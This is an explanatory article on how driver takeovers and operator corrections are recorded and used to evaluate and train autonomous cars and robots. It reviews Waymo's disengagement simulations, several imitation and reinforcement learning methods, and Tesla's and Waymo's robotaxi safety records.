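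The carmaker makes part of this selection by limiting where the system works. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues analysed data from thousands of cars with General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, and note that it then worked only on mapped motorways and trunk roads. A log from those cars could hardly show how the system would handle a child on a residential street. The 9,863 takeovers at turns, lane changes and stops leave a similar gap. The driver took over just as the hard part began, often because the system could not do it, so the log contains the approach to the junction but not the system's attempt to cross it.

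It is less certain how far drivers themselves avoid using the system in hard conditions. Tests before the study of commuters at Porsche hint that some do, since people new to the system used it more cautiously. This would make the system look safer than it is, and more data from the same users would not correct the error. A company could check for it by comparing the roads, weather and times of day when drivers had the system on with those when it was available but off.

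### Replaying takeovers in a simulator

The best-documented attempt to recover the missing outcomes comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles driven without one up to September 2020. The operators were there to watch the system, so inattention and selective use were probably smaller problems than with ordinary drivers.

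Waymo counted every disengagement, meaning any time the car left automated mode, and simulated what would have happened otherwise:

1. The simulator started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. It gave the recorded sensor data to the software version that had been driving at the time, and calculated the path the car would have taken.
2. Engineers checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. If it didn't, they counted no contact.
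3. If the paths did overlap, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision, and checked again.

The third step is needed because other people react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that begins to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the replay lets the Waymo car slow down but keeps the recorded path of the car behind, the two collide, even though the real driver would probably have slowed down too.

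The cars were involved in 20 actual contacts, and the simulation produced contact after another 27 disengagements. Two of the actual contacts were somewhat worse in simulation without the operator taking over, so Waymo counted them as simulated contacts. The published totals are therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, or 47 in all. By this estimate, the cars would have had more than twice as many contacts without operators.

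More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Since 29 did lead to contact, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements. Without the simulation, limits set as in the invented example would have ranged from about 20 contacts to more than 29,000, so nearly everything the estimate adds to the log comes from the simulator.

The simulation also changed the picture of what kind of accident the system was likely to have:

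| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| At an angle, mostly from crossing or turning traffic | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

An operator can do little to stop another driver from running into the back of a Waymo car, but can often see a car about to pull out and brake for it. The operators therefore removed collisions with cars pulling out from the record, so the actual contacts alone made being hit from behind look like the main risk. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

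In four of the simulated contacts, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing to turn right. The operator took over each time, but in the simulation the Waymo car made the turn and the two collided. Most of the simulated contacts involved a mistake by the other road user, but a driverless car still has to deal with those mistakes.

### How the other driver reacts

These results depend on Waymo's models of how other people behave. In one replay, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If Waymo had assumed an alert driver, the replay might have ended without a collision.

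For simplicity, the published results use models that give a single response to each situation. This can give the wrong number of collisions, as an invented example shows. Two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes to a stop. The driver behind brakes just as hard, but only after a reaction time of t seconds. The second car travels 20t metres before it starts to brake, so the cars collide if t is more than one second. A model in which everyone reacts in 0.9 seconds gives no collisions in a hundred such replays. If a quarter of real drivers take longer than a second, there should be about 25.

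Schwall and colleagues note that a simulation can instead use a range of responses and calculate the probability of contact, though this is more complicated. They describe their own results as informative but not definitive. The replays last only a few seconds, which limits the error a wrong model can introduce but also leaves out problems that take longer to develop.

Some newer work uses simpler assumptions. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) simulates variations on crashes, not takeovers, to find out what a driverless car would have done. The other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the driverless car does. If engineers replayed takeovers this way, the other car could hit a vehicle that its driver would have avoided, or it could repeat a swerve that its driver made only because of the takeover, and so miss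 a collision that would have happened.

Wang and Zhou simulated the opposite case, what a human driver would have done while the system was in control. They fitted a simple braking model to drivers' behavior after takeovers, then started it from the assisted car's actual position and speed one second earlier. A takeover was more likely when the assisted car was closing on the car ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the simulated driver would have. Including this comparison improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. Such a comparison can show that the system brakes later than people do, but a driver may take over for that reason even if the system would have stopped in time.

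A replay also depends on what the sensors recorded. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers as cases of rapid closing. In 97 of them, the video showed a car ahead that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. If engineers replayed such a case from those signals alone, the simulated car might drive through the place where the car ahead had been without a collision.

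### What a takeover record should keep

*Physical AI* recommends keeping the whole sequence, from the system's own driving through the takeover to the point where the system resumes, and marking who was in control throughout. The record should also contain what triggered the takeover, the action the system proposed, the action carried out and the outcome. The proposed action is particularly useful because once the person has control, it may be the only evidence of what the system was about to do. A path planned a few seconds ahead can show that the system was already slowing for the van, but not that it would have stopped in time.

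The survey also separates a takeover that only prevents harm from one that shows how to finish the task. An operator who pulls a robot's arm away from a cup shows where the arm should not have been, but not how to pick up the cup. If an operator corrects the robot's grip and the robot then completes the task, the attempt should still count as assisted. Otherwise, a company could raise its robot's apparent success rate by having operators step in earlier and hand back control sooner.

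Many cars on the road record much less than this. BlueCruise's main recording module stored nothing from the San Antonio crash, and the one in the Philadelphia crash was designed to keep only the last two seconds before impact. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum. A carmaker might therefore get even the count of 2 crashes in the invented example wrong. The NTSB recommends that American regulators require new cars with Level 2 systems to record when the system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave the driver, and whether any part of it had a fault.

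Recording the driver's gaze during ordinary stretches, not just around takeovers, would also help engineers estimate what a car would do alone. They could then give less weight to a stretch without a takeover if the driver was looking at a screen. They could also replay some stretches without takeovers to look for errors that may have gone unnoticed because nothing happened to be in the way.

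## Can records of takeovers be turned into training for acting alone?

A takeover log doesn't show whether the takeover was necessary or what the system should have done instead, so anyone who trains a system on such logs has to assume something about what a takeover means.

### Copying the correction

The simplest assumption is that the person's correction was right. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts DAgger to human experts on this basis. The learner drives until the expert judges that the car is in an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's driving during these recoveries is added to the training data, and a new policy trains on the enlarged dataset. Unlike in DAgger, the expert never has to steer while the wheel has no effect on the car.

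Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over roughly a kilometre, a policy trained by plain cloning left the road six times and had one collision. Over a similar distance, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They caution that this was too little driving for the results to be statistically significant.

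They also found a use for takeovers that doesn't depend on the quality of the correction. Their learner was a group of neural networks, and they measured its doubt by how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as when it started below it. A system acting alone could use the threshold to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller.

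The quality of the person's corrections limits how well the method works. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that the expert has information the learner lacks, so a correction prompted by a siren the learner can't hear would still be misleading.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A driving model that copies late corrections learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to keep its distance. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover itself as the training signal. The system's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to get more reward, then reduces takeovers and discourages earlier actions that tend to lead to them.

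This assumes that people recognise mistakes more reliably than they correct them. To test it, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors who acted badly but judged well. A separate function Q estimated how much future reward each action would bring, and the supervisor usually took over when

Q(supervisor's action) > Q(learner's action) + δ

where δ is the size of error that the supervisor tolerates. With a smaller δ, the supervisor steps in for smaller mistakes.

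On a simulated hopping robot, one supervisor could score only about 15 on a scale where 100 is a good expert's score. With this supervisor's help, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. RLIF's results depended heavily on the timing of the takeovers. With a poor supervisor for a two-legged walker, it scored 103 when takeovers followed the rule above and 19 when they came at random. In a test with a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole and succeeded every time.

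Drivers' takeovers are much less informative than those of the simulated supervisors. If a driver takes over to make a turn that the system can't make, penalizing the takeover teaches the system to avoid junctions. The system gets no penalty for errors the driver misses. Luo and colleagues found that their method performed worse when the function that decided when to take over was less accurate.

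Some methods use both the takeover and the correction. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a simulated car on human corrections and its own free exploration, with penalties for each takeover and for disturbing the traffic behind. Nobody has to write a reward for good driving by hand. But the car has to explore, as the learner in RLIF does, and a carmaker can't easily allow that on public roads.

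### Weighting the moments around a takeover

A correction usually comes after something has already gone wrong. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built this into behaviour cloning with a system called Sirius. It sorts recorded actions into human demonstrations, corrections, the robot's actions just before a takeover, and the robot's other actions. Each action then gets the weight

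weight = desired share of its group / actual share of its group

Corrections get a target share of one half, and the 15 actions before each takeover get zero. At the robot's speed, 15 actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

In an invented example, 10% of the actions are corrections, 5% come just before a takeover, 20% are demonstrations and 65% are the robot's other actions. A correction then has a weight of 5, a demonstration 1, and each of the robot's other actions about 0.46. The robot's uneventful work still counts as a good example, but much less than a correction.

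Liu and colleagues tested the resulting policies without the operator. Sirius's success rate was 8% higher than the best earlier method's in simulation and 27% higher on real robots. Performance peaked when corrections made up half of the training data, and it fell when training weighted the actions before a takeover the same as any others. On a task of fitting a nut over a peg, Liu and colleagues kept only 500 of more than 3,000 recorded attempts, first discarding those with the fewest takeovers. The policy did at least as well as when they kept everything, so most of the attempts with few takeovers added little.

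Each task had only one operator, so the two-second window may not suit other people. The records also contained no failed attempts, because the operator rescued every attempt that was failing, and no weighting could make up for that. When Liu and colleagues ran a standard reinforcement learning method on these records, it learned poorly which actions were valuable and did much worse than Sirius.

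### Ranking the person's path above the machine's

Preference methods learn from comparisons. A model gives each path a score s, and a common formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(human's path is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_machine − s_human))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the human's path scores two points higher. Training raises this probability for every takeover in the log. TakeAD, a driving method that Ren and colleagues describe, learns from takeovers this way.

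In driving, the comparison is unreliable because nobody knows how the machine's plan would have turned out. If the takeover was unnecessary, the ranking is wrong, and if it was late, the ranking rewards a late response. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid paired comparisons and adapt an idea from APO, a robotics method that needs only a judgment of whether an action was desirable.

### Moving corrections earlier

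The study by Ren and colleagues is the most direct test of whether carmakers' existing logs can improve a driving model. The study's 11,162 takeover segments mostly involve following the route (35.8%), changing lanes (33.5%) and avoiding obstacles (22.3%). The method has four steps.

1. **Propose other paths.** For each moment in the log, a program takes the path the car actually drove over the next six seconds and makes five copies in which the human's correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier. It adds the 32 paths that the deployed model proposes for that moment and three randomly stretched or squeezed versions of each. With the recorded path, this makes 134 candidates.
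2. **Score them.** A second network, the scorer, sees the scene from above and gives each candidate a score.
3. **Replace some training targets.** The best candidate replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher.
4. **Retrain the driving model.** The part of the model that plans and selects paths learns to imitate the new targets. The rest doesn't change, and the car doesn't need the scorer on the road.

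To shift a correction, the program uses the car's recorded positions. If p(s) is where the car was s seconds after the current moment, measured from its current position, a correction shifted by Δ seconds gives

new path(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

Suppose a driver began to steer round a street cleaner three seconds after the current moment. With Δ = 2, the steering in the new path begins after one second, and subtracting p(Δ) makes the path start at the car's current position. The program rejects a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction by more than 30 degrees. Some shifted paths still ran off the road, for example because they began a turn too soon. This is one reason the method also needs the model's own paths.

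The scorer learns from two signals. In normal driving and after takeovers, it learns to pick the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, that signal has only a tenth of the weight, and a second one lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the others:

loss = log(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

Here s_others is a kind of average of the other candidates' scores. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 2.13 if the recorded path's score is two points higher, and 0.13 if it is two points lower. Training therefore lowers the recorded path's score relative to the others without treating any particular alternative as right.

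This allows for both late and unnecessary takeovers. If the driver was late, the scorer can choose an earlier correction, and if the takeover was unnecessary, it can choose the system's original plan. But the log doesn't record which happened, so the scorer has to rely on what good driving looks like in similar scenes. Its choices are far from perfect. On ordinary human driving, the path it chose ended an average of 4.3 metres from the driver's position after six seconds, compared with 12.2 metres for a random choice and 0.8 metres for the best available candidate.

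### What happened in 587 rebuilt scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in closed loop. They rebuilt scenes from takeover logs held out of training, using 4D Gaussian splatting, which represents a moving scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. A computer can then draw what the car's sensors would have recorded from a slightly different position. A run succeeded if the model produced valid paths and passed automated checks, mainly for collisions with other road users, obstacles and kerbs.

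| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | After copying the drivers | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
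| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

(The scene counts for each type follow from the published percentages.)

Copying the drivers helped overall, mostly in left turns, at junctions and with oncoming vehicles. But it didn't help in cut-in scenes, the most common type in the test, where it succeeded in five fewer scenes than the deployed model, a drop that could be chance. Across the whole test, the full method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the deployed model and 37 more than plain copying. In one example, a pedestrian entered the car's path. The deployed model braked at only about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time.

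Both the shifted corrections and the random variations seem to matter. Without the random variations, success fell from 81.48% to 73.23% on a nearly identical set of scenes. With only the three smallest shifts, up to 1.5 seconds, success was 75.93%, which suggests that many corrections needed to start at least two seconds earlier. Limiting how many targets were replaced may also have helped. The full method replaced about 34% of the targets in the six seconds before a takeover. Without the limits, it replaced about 78%, and success fell from 81.39% to 79.36%, though that difference is small enough to be chance. Training the scorer on pairs that favoured the driver's path gave 76.31%.

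The deployed model passed 416 of the 587 scenes, even though a driver had taken over in every one. Some of those takeovers were presumably unnecessary. Others may have dealt with faults that a collision check doesn't catch, such as missing a turn.

All the scenes come from takeovers, so they are harder than ordinary driving, and a success rate of 81.60% doesn't mean that the car would fail on one trip in five. The test contains no ordinary driving, so it also can't be used to check whether retraining introduced new errors in situations that the old model handled well.

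The other traffic followed its recorded path whatever the model did, so the score could be too low in some scenes and too high in others, as with simple replays of takeovers.

### Robots that practise

A robot can drop a shirt without hurting anyone, so its builders can let it fail and record what happens. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence did this in *π∗0.6*. Their model uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot's movements. It first learned from demonstrations, then attempted tasks on real robots, sometimes with an operator who could take over and sometimes without one. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

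From these attempts, a second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. The difference between its predictions before and after a series of actions shows whether those actions helped:

advantage = (predicted steps left before) − (steps taken) − (predicted steps left after)

If the network predicts 100 remaining steps and, ten steps later, predicts 70, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 70 = 20. If it predicts 95 instead, the advantage is −5. The robot's model trains on all the actions, good and bad, each labeled positive if its advantage was above a threshold. When the robot is in use, the model always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that accompanied progress in training.

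A fixed window before each takeover is unnecessary here because the network can evaluate each part of the robot's attempt separately. Corrections are an exception and always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the operators correct well.

The final model completed more than twice as many espresso and varied-laundry tasks per hour as it had before practising, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

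Two of the experiments used no corrections. In the first, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, and two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised the number of items it folded per hour by 50%. In the second, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar faced up, which the robot often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. A box-assembly experiment combined 600 unassisted attempts in each round with 360 in which an operator could help. Output per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second, but this doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

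Amin and colleagues say they didn't rely on corrections alone because a takeover disrupts the task, operators are inconsistent, and a correction can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. In their experience, corrections are good for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and the robot's own attempts refine the rest. People still had to judge the results and reset the scene between attempts. In April 2026, the company followed this model with a more general one, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) calls a "steerable generalist".

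### Letting a car make mistakes in simulation

Cars need a safer place to practise. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from ordinary driving records at comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot. They trained a neural network, called a world model, on 400,000 one-minute segments of real driving, or about 6,700 hours. The world model generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement, so a driving policy could steer through the generated images and encounter the results of its own mistakes.

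The policy also needs examples of what it should have done. During training, the world model receives a short stretch of the recording from a few seconds later, which shows where the human driver ended up. It predicts a path back there from wherever the policy has drifted, and the policy learns to produce that path without the future recording. These predicted paths replace the corrections that DAgger gets from an expert, so nobody has to sit in the car to provide them.

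Goff and colleagues also tried a simpler simulator, which estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and redraws the image from a new position. They compared three policies in a separate driving simulator:

| | Copied recordings only | Practised in redrawn images | Practised in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
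| Average error on recorded driving | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that only copied had the lowest error on the recordings but failed most of the driving tests. It often failed to recover from even small errors in its starting position.

Practice in simulation brought its own form of causal confusion. Redrawn images become more distorted as the car gets further from its recorded path, so a policy can use the distortion, which real cameras don't produce, to tell which way to steer. To discourage this, Goff and colleagues limited how much information about the image could reach the part of the policy that chooses actions.

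A group of 500 openpilot users had access to both of the practised policies for about two months, and they kept the system switched on for about half of the distance they drove. This shows that the system was useful as driver assistance, but the drivers were still supervising it, and a conventional controller handled the speed.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a later openpilot model and trained it to follow a route through city streets. They let it drive in reconstructed scenes, and a program with access to a map worked out a path back whenever the car drifted. They tested the models on 433 other scenes, where good progress along the route scores 1 and a serious error, such as leaving the road or causing a collision, scores 0. The average score rose from 0.377 for the original model to 0.766 after training on human driving logs, and to 0.907 after practice in the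 simulator. The original model couldn't follow a route at all, which probably accounts for much of the first gain.

Corrections in situations the model itself reached were the most valuable part of the practice. Leaving them out of the final round of training lowered the score by 0.117. In a test on an earlier version, adding direct imitation of the human drivers in the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Gao and colleagues point out that once the car is somewhere the human never went, the log describes a different position and moment from the car's.

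The simulator training didn't improve braking. The car ran into something ahead of it in about 15 scenes both before and after. When the researchers removed a hand-written rule that slows the car for a vehicle in front, the number rose to 76. The training targets never included slowing down, so this kind of training might still be able to teach braking. But their simulator was poorly suited to teaching it, because the other traffic again followed its recorded path and didn't react to the car.

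### When takeovers become rare

Takeovers are most frequent while a system still performs poorly. In the last round of HG-DAgger's training, the expert supplied fewer corrections than planned because the car no longer got into trouble often enough. A fleet with one takeover every 10 kilometres collects 11,162 of them in about 110,000 kilometres. With one every 10,000 kilometres, it has to drive about 110 million kilometres to collect the same number, and many of those takeovers will be unnecessary.

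The records still provide real situations that were difficult for the system, which are hard to invent, along with a rough idea of how a person would respond. Ren and colleagues improved their model with these records alone and used simulation only to test it. The improved model braked earlier for a pedestrian, a behavior that neither Goff and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tried to teach in their simulators.

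However, a takeover ends the system's own attempt, so it can't show whether the system would have recovered. In these studies, that information came from robots that were free to fail and from simulated cars that could drift out of their lanes. A carmaker could add this information to its takeover records by replaying the takeovers in a simulator, as Waymo did, and training the new model on the results. The simulated drivers would need to react to what the model does.

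## Did driver assistance lead to driverless cars?

Waymo and Tesla both carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, but they disagreed for years about how to develop such cars. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project, which tried driver assistance in the early 2010s and abandoned it. Tesla sells driver assistance to the public and uses its customers' driving to improve the technology in its robotaxis, so it has tested the value of supervised-use data on a far larger scale than any laboratory.

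### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012, Google wanted to find out whether people outside the project would find its software useful. Some of its employees volunteered to use self-driving Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), they had signed a promise to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was filming them.

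The volunteers loved the system but stopped watching the road. While the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour, one turned round and searched the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

Google considered ways to keep drivers alert, but research it cites found that drivers were slow to take back control. In one study, they needed between five and eight seconds to do so safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, and at 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly 500 metres in that time. Even after responding, a driver may not understand what is happening around the car. Google decided to build cars that would never need a driver, partly because such cars could also serve people who can't drive.

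The test was a good reason not to sell an unfinished system to commuters, but it didn't show how much a policy can learn from supervised driving. Inattentive supervisors do make the data less reliable, though.

### Jumping and flying

In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who led the project, argued more broadly that driver assistance would not grow into self-driving, and gave three reasons. He compared waiting for it to do so with practising jumps in the hope of learning to fly.

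The better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver becomes, as the commuters had shown.

The two kinds of system also need a different balance of errors. Nobody would buy a car that kept braking for no reason, so designers make an assistance system brake only when it is fairly sure. It might then prevent half of the crashes the driver would otherwise have, which is a great improvement. But a driverless car has nobody to prevent the other half, so it has to detect danger much better, and Urmson thought this required more sensors.

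Finally, driver assistance systems and driverless cars should respond differently to uncertainty. If it is unclear whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, an assistance system has to leave the decision to the driver, while a driverless car can slow down and check again.

Urmson also estimated how reliable the system would have to be. He put human mistakes that lead to crashes at about one per 100,000 miles, and assumed that a self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile. To match people, it could make one crash-causing decision in

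100,000 × 1,000 = 100,000,000

This probably exaggerates the difficulty, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, and a later decision can often correct an earlier mistake. But it shows why a policy that looks almost perfect on recorded driving may still be far from good enough.

The points about errors and doubt apply best to the emergency braking systems of the time, which did nothing until a crash was close. They apply less well to a Level 2 system that drives through a city by itself while a driver watches, because the same policy could run without the driver. The argument about attention applies to both. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*, Urmson later cited a fatal crash in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver responded to a truck that pulled in front of the car.

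The Star's *Tesla’s Autopilot won’t achieve full autonomy, Waymo CEO says* (2021) reports that in January 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, called it a "misconception" that a company can simply keep developing driver assistance until it jumps to full autonomy. A month earlier, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was "extremely confident" that customers in some places would get full autonomy in 2021, according to Government Technology, but they did not get it that year.

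### Ten billion miles

Tesla's main system for customers is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system.

Tesla's argument for using data from supervised driving is that a larger fleet encounters more rare events. If a ladder falls from a lorry once every ten million miles, a fleet that drives ten billion miles will encounter this about 1,000 times, while one that drives 270 million miles will encounter it about 27 times. On an earnings call in spring 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said its cars had driven nearly ten billion miles with FSD. Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026) reports that the company also has a dedicated test fleet but relies mainly on its customers to refine the technology.

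This is a reasonable argument, but a log of 1,000 encounters with falling ladders may include hardly any that the system handled by itself. If drivers took over in 990 of them, Tesla has 990 examples of what people do and ten of what its system does.

In January 2026, when Tesla's fleet had covered just over seven billion miles, Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data". He had previously suggested that six billion would be enough, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). By early May the fleet had passed ten billion miles, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, as Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD* reports. Customers' cars still needed a driver to supervise them, and Musk had postponed the unsupervised version to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

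On 22 January, when it was still well short of the ten-billion-mile threshold, Tesla began giving robotaxi rides in Austin with nobody supervising on board. So Tesla didn't need ten billion miles to run a small service in one city, and reaching that number later was not enough to let customers stop watching the road. This is about what one would expect if the content of the miles matters more than their number.

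Tesla also uses the fleet's record as evidence of safety. Its figures show one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for American drivers. Carscoops notes that most FSD miles are on highways, where crashes are less common than in cities, and Electrek adds that Tesla counts crashes differently from the national data. Tesla includes crashes in which the driver or the system switched FSD off shortly before the impact, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, so the count covers cases where the driver took over too late. But it leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented by taking over in time, and the number of those is unknown.

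Outsiders would at least need to know how often drivers take over, and why, to estimate how FSD would do alone. Fortune (2025) described a crowd-sourced tracker as the most reliable public data on the technology. Musk has Tesla's internal figures on disengagements.

### Robotaxis with a monitor on board

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars. Each had a safety monitor in a front seat, who kept a finger on a switch that could stop the car. In about eight months, Tesla reported 14 crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator (Bloomberg Government, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). The cars had driven roughly 800,000 miles by then, which Fortune (2026) calculated as one crash every 57,000 miles.

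That is about 90 times as often as the collisions in Tesla's figures for customers using FSD, mostly because those figures count only major collisions, while the reports to NHTSA include slow bumps. Electrek's list of the first nine crashes includes a car that backed into something at 6 miles an hour and another that hit a fixed object in a car park. It also includes collisions with a cyclist, an animal, and an SUV in a construction zone.

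Electrek put the robotaxis' crash rate at about four times that of human drivers in similar city conditions. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares the robotaxis with taxi drivers, who by one older estimate crash a third less often than other drivers. By that comparison, the robotaxis would crash about six times as often. Both figures are rough, because people don't report many of the bumps that a robotaxi company has to report. Electrek also compared the robotaxis with Waymo's cars, which had no monitor on board and had one reported crash per 98,600 miles.

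The critics are right that the monitors make these numbers worse for Tesla. Each crash happened even though somebody was there to prevent it, and as Electrek notes, nobody outside Tesla knows how many others the monitors did prevent. The 14 crashes are therefore more like a lower limit on how many the cars would have had without monitors, as the two crashes were in the earlier example with a hundred takeovers. Without a count of takeovers, we can't calculate an upper limit for Tesla.

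### Robotaxis without a monitor

In January 2026, Tesla removed the safety monitors from "a few" of its robotaxis in Austin, according to a post by Elluswamy quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By August, the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a site that follows the fleet, saw signs that all the robotaxis in Austin were running without monitors, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026).

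The early crash reports for these cars look much better. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports only two incidents from mid-June to mid-July. In both, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla, and nobody was hurt. According to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026), Elluswamy told investors in July that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and had "zero notable incidents". He didn't define "notable", but he evidently didn't count these two incidents.

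Removing the monitors probably didn't make the cars safer. Tesla changed its software over the same months and presumably removed the monitors first from the cars and routes where it expected the least trouble. The mileage was also small. 吴 (2026), in *事故最少、车却越来越少，特斯拉Robotaxi到底怎么了？*, noted that Tesla seemed to have the best accident record in the country but that its fleet was much smaller than Waymo's.

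The mileage then grew quickly. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Its first safety report on the service, in October, put the total at 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles) by 18 October, with no injuries. IT之家's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告发布* (2026) adds that Tesla estimated from local police data that human drivers would have had about nine crashes with injuries over the same distance, and about four in which an airbag went off.

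### What can zero injuries prove?

A clean record over a short distance may be luck. A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how much luck is plausible. Suppose crashes with injuries happen independently at an average rate of r per million miles. The chance of none in n million miles is then e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty, set this chance to 0.05:

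e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

So if nothing happens in n million miles, the true rate is probably below 3/n per million miles, with 95% confidence.

Live in the Future applied this to Tesla's first 380,000 miles, using a human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. Tesla would have needed about 1.08 million miles (3/2.78) without an injury crash to show that its cars did better than people. The table repeats the calculation for October, and assumes that nobody was hurt in the first 380,000 miles either.

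| Miles without an injury | Upper limit on Tesla's rate, per million miles | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380,000 (July) | 7.9 | 1.1 | 35% |
| 1.08 million | 2.78 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 3.1 million (October) | 0.97 | 8.6 | 0.02% |

In July, Tesla's record provided almost no evidence. Average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of doing just as well, and Tesla's true rate could have been nearly three times theirs.

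By October, the upper limit had fallen to about a third of the human rate. So unless the count is incomplete or the comparison with human drivers is badly wrong, Tesla's robotaxis injure people less often than average drivers do.

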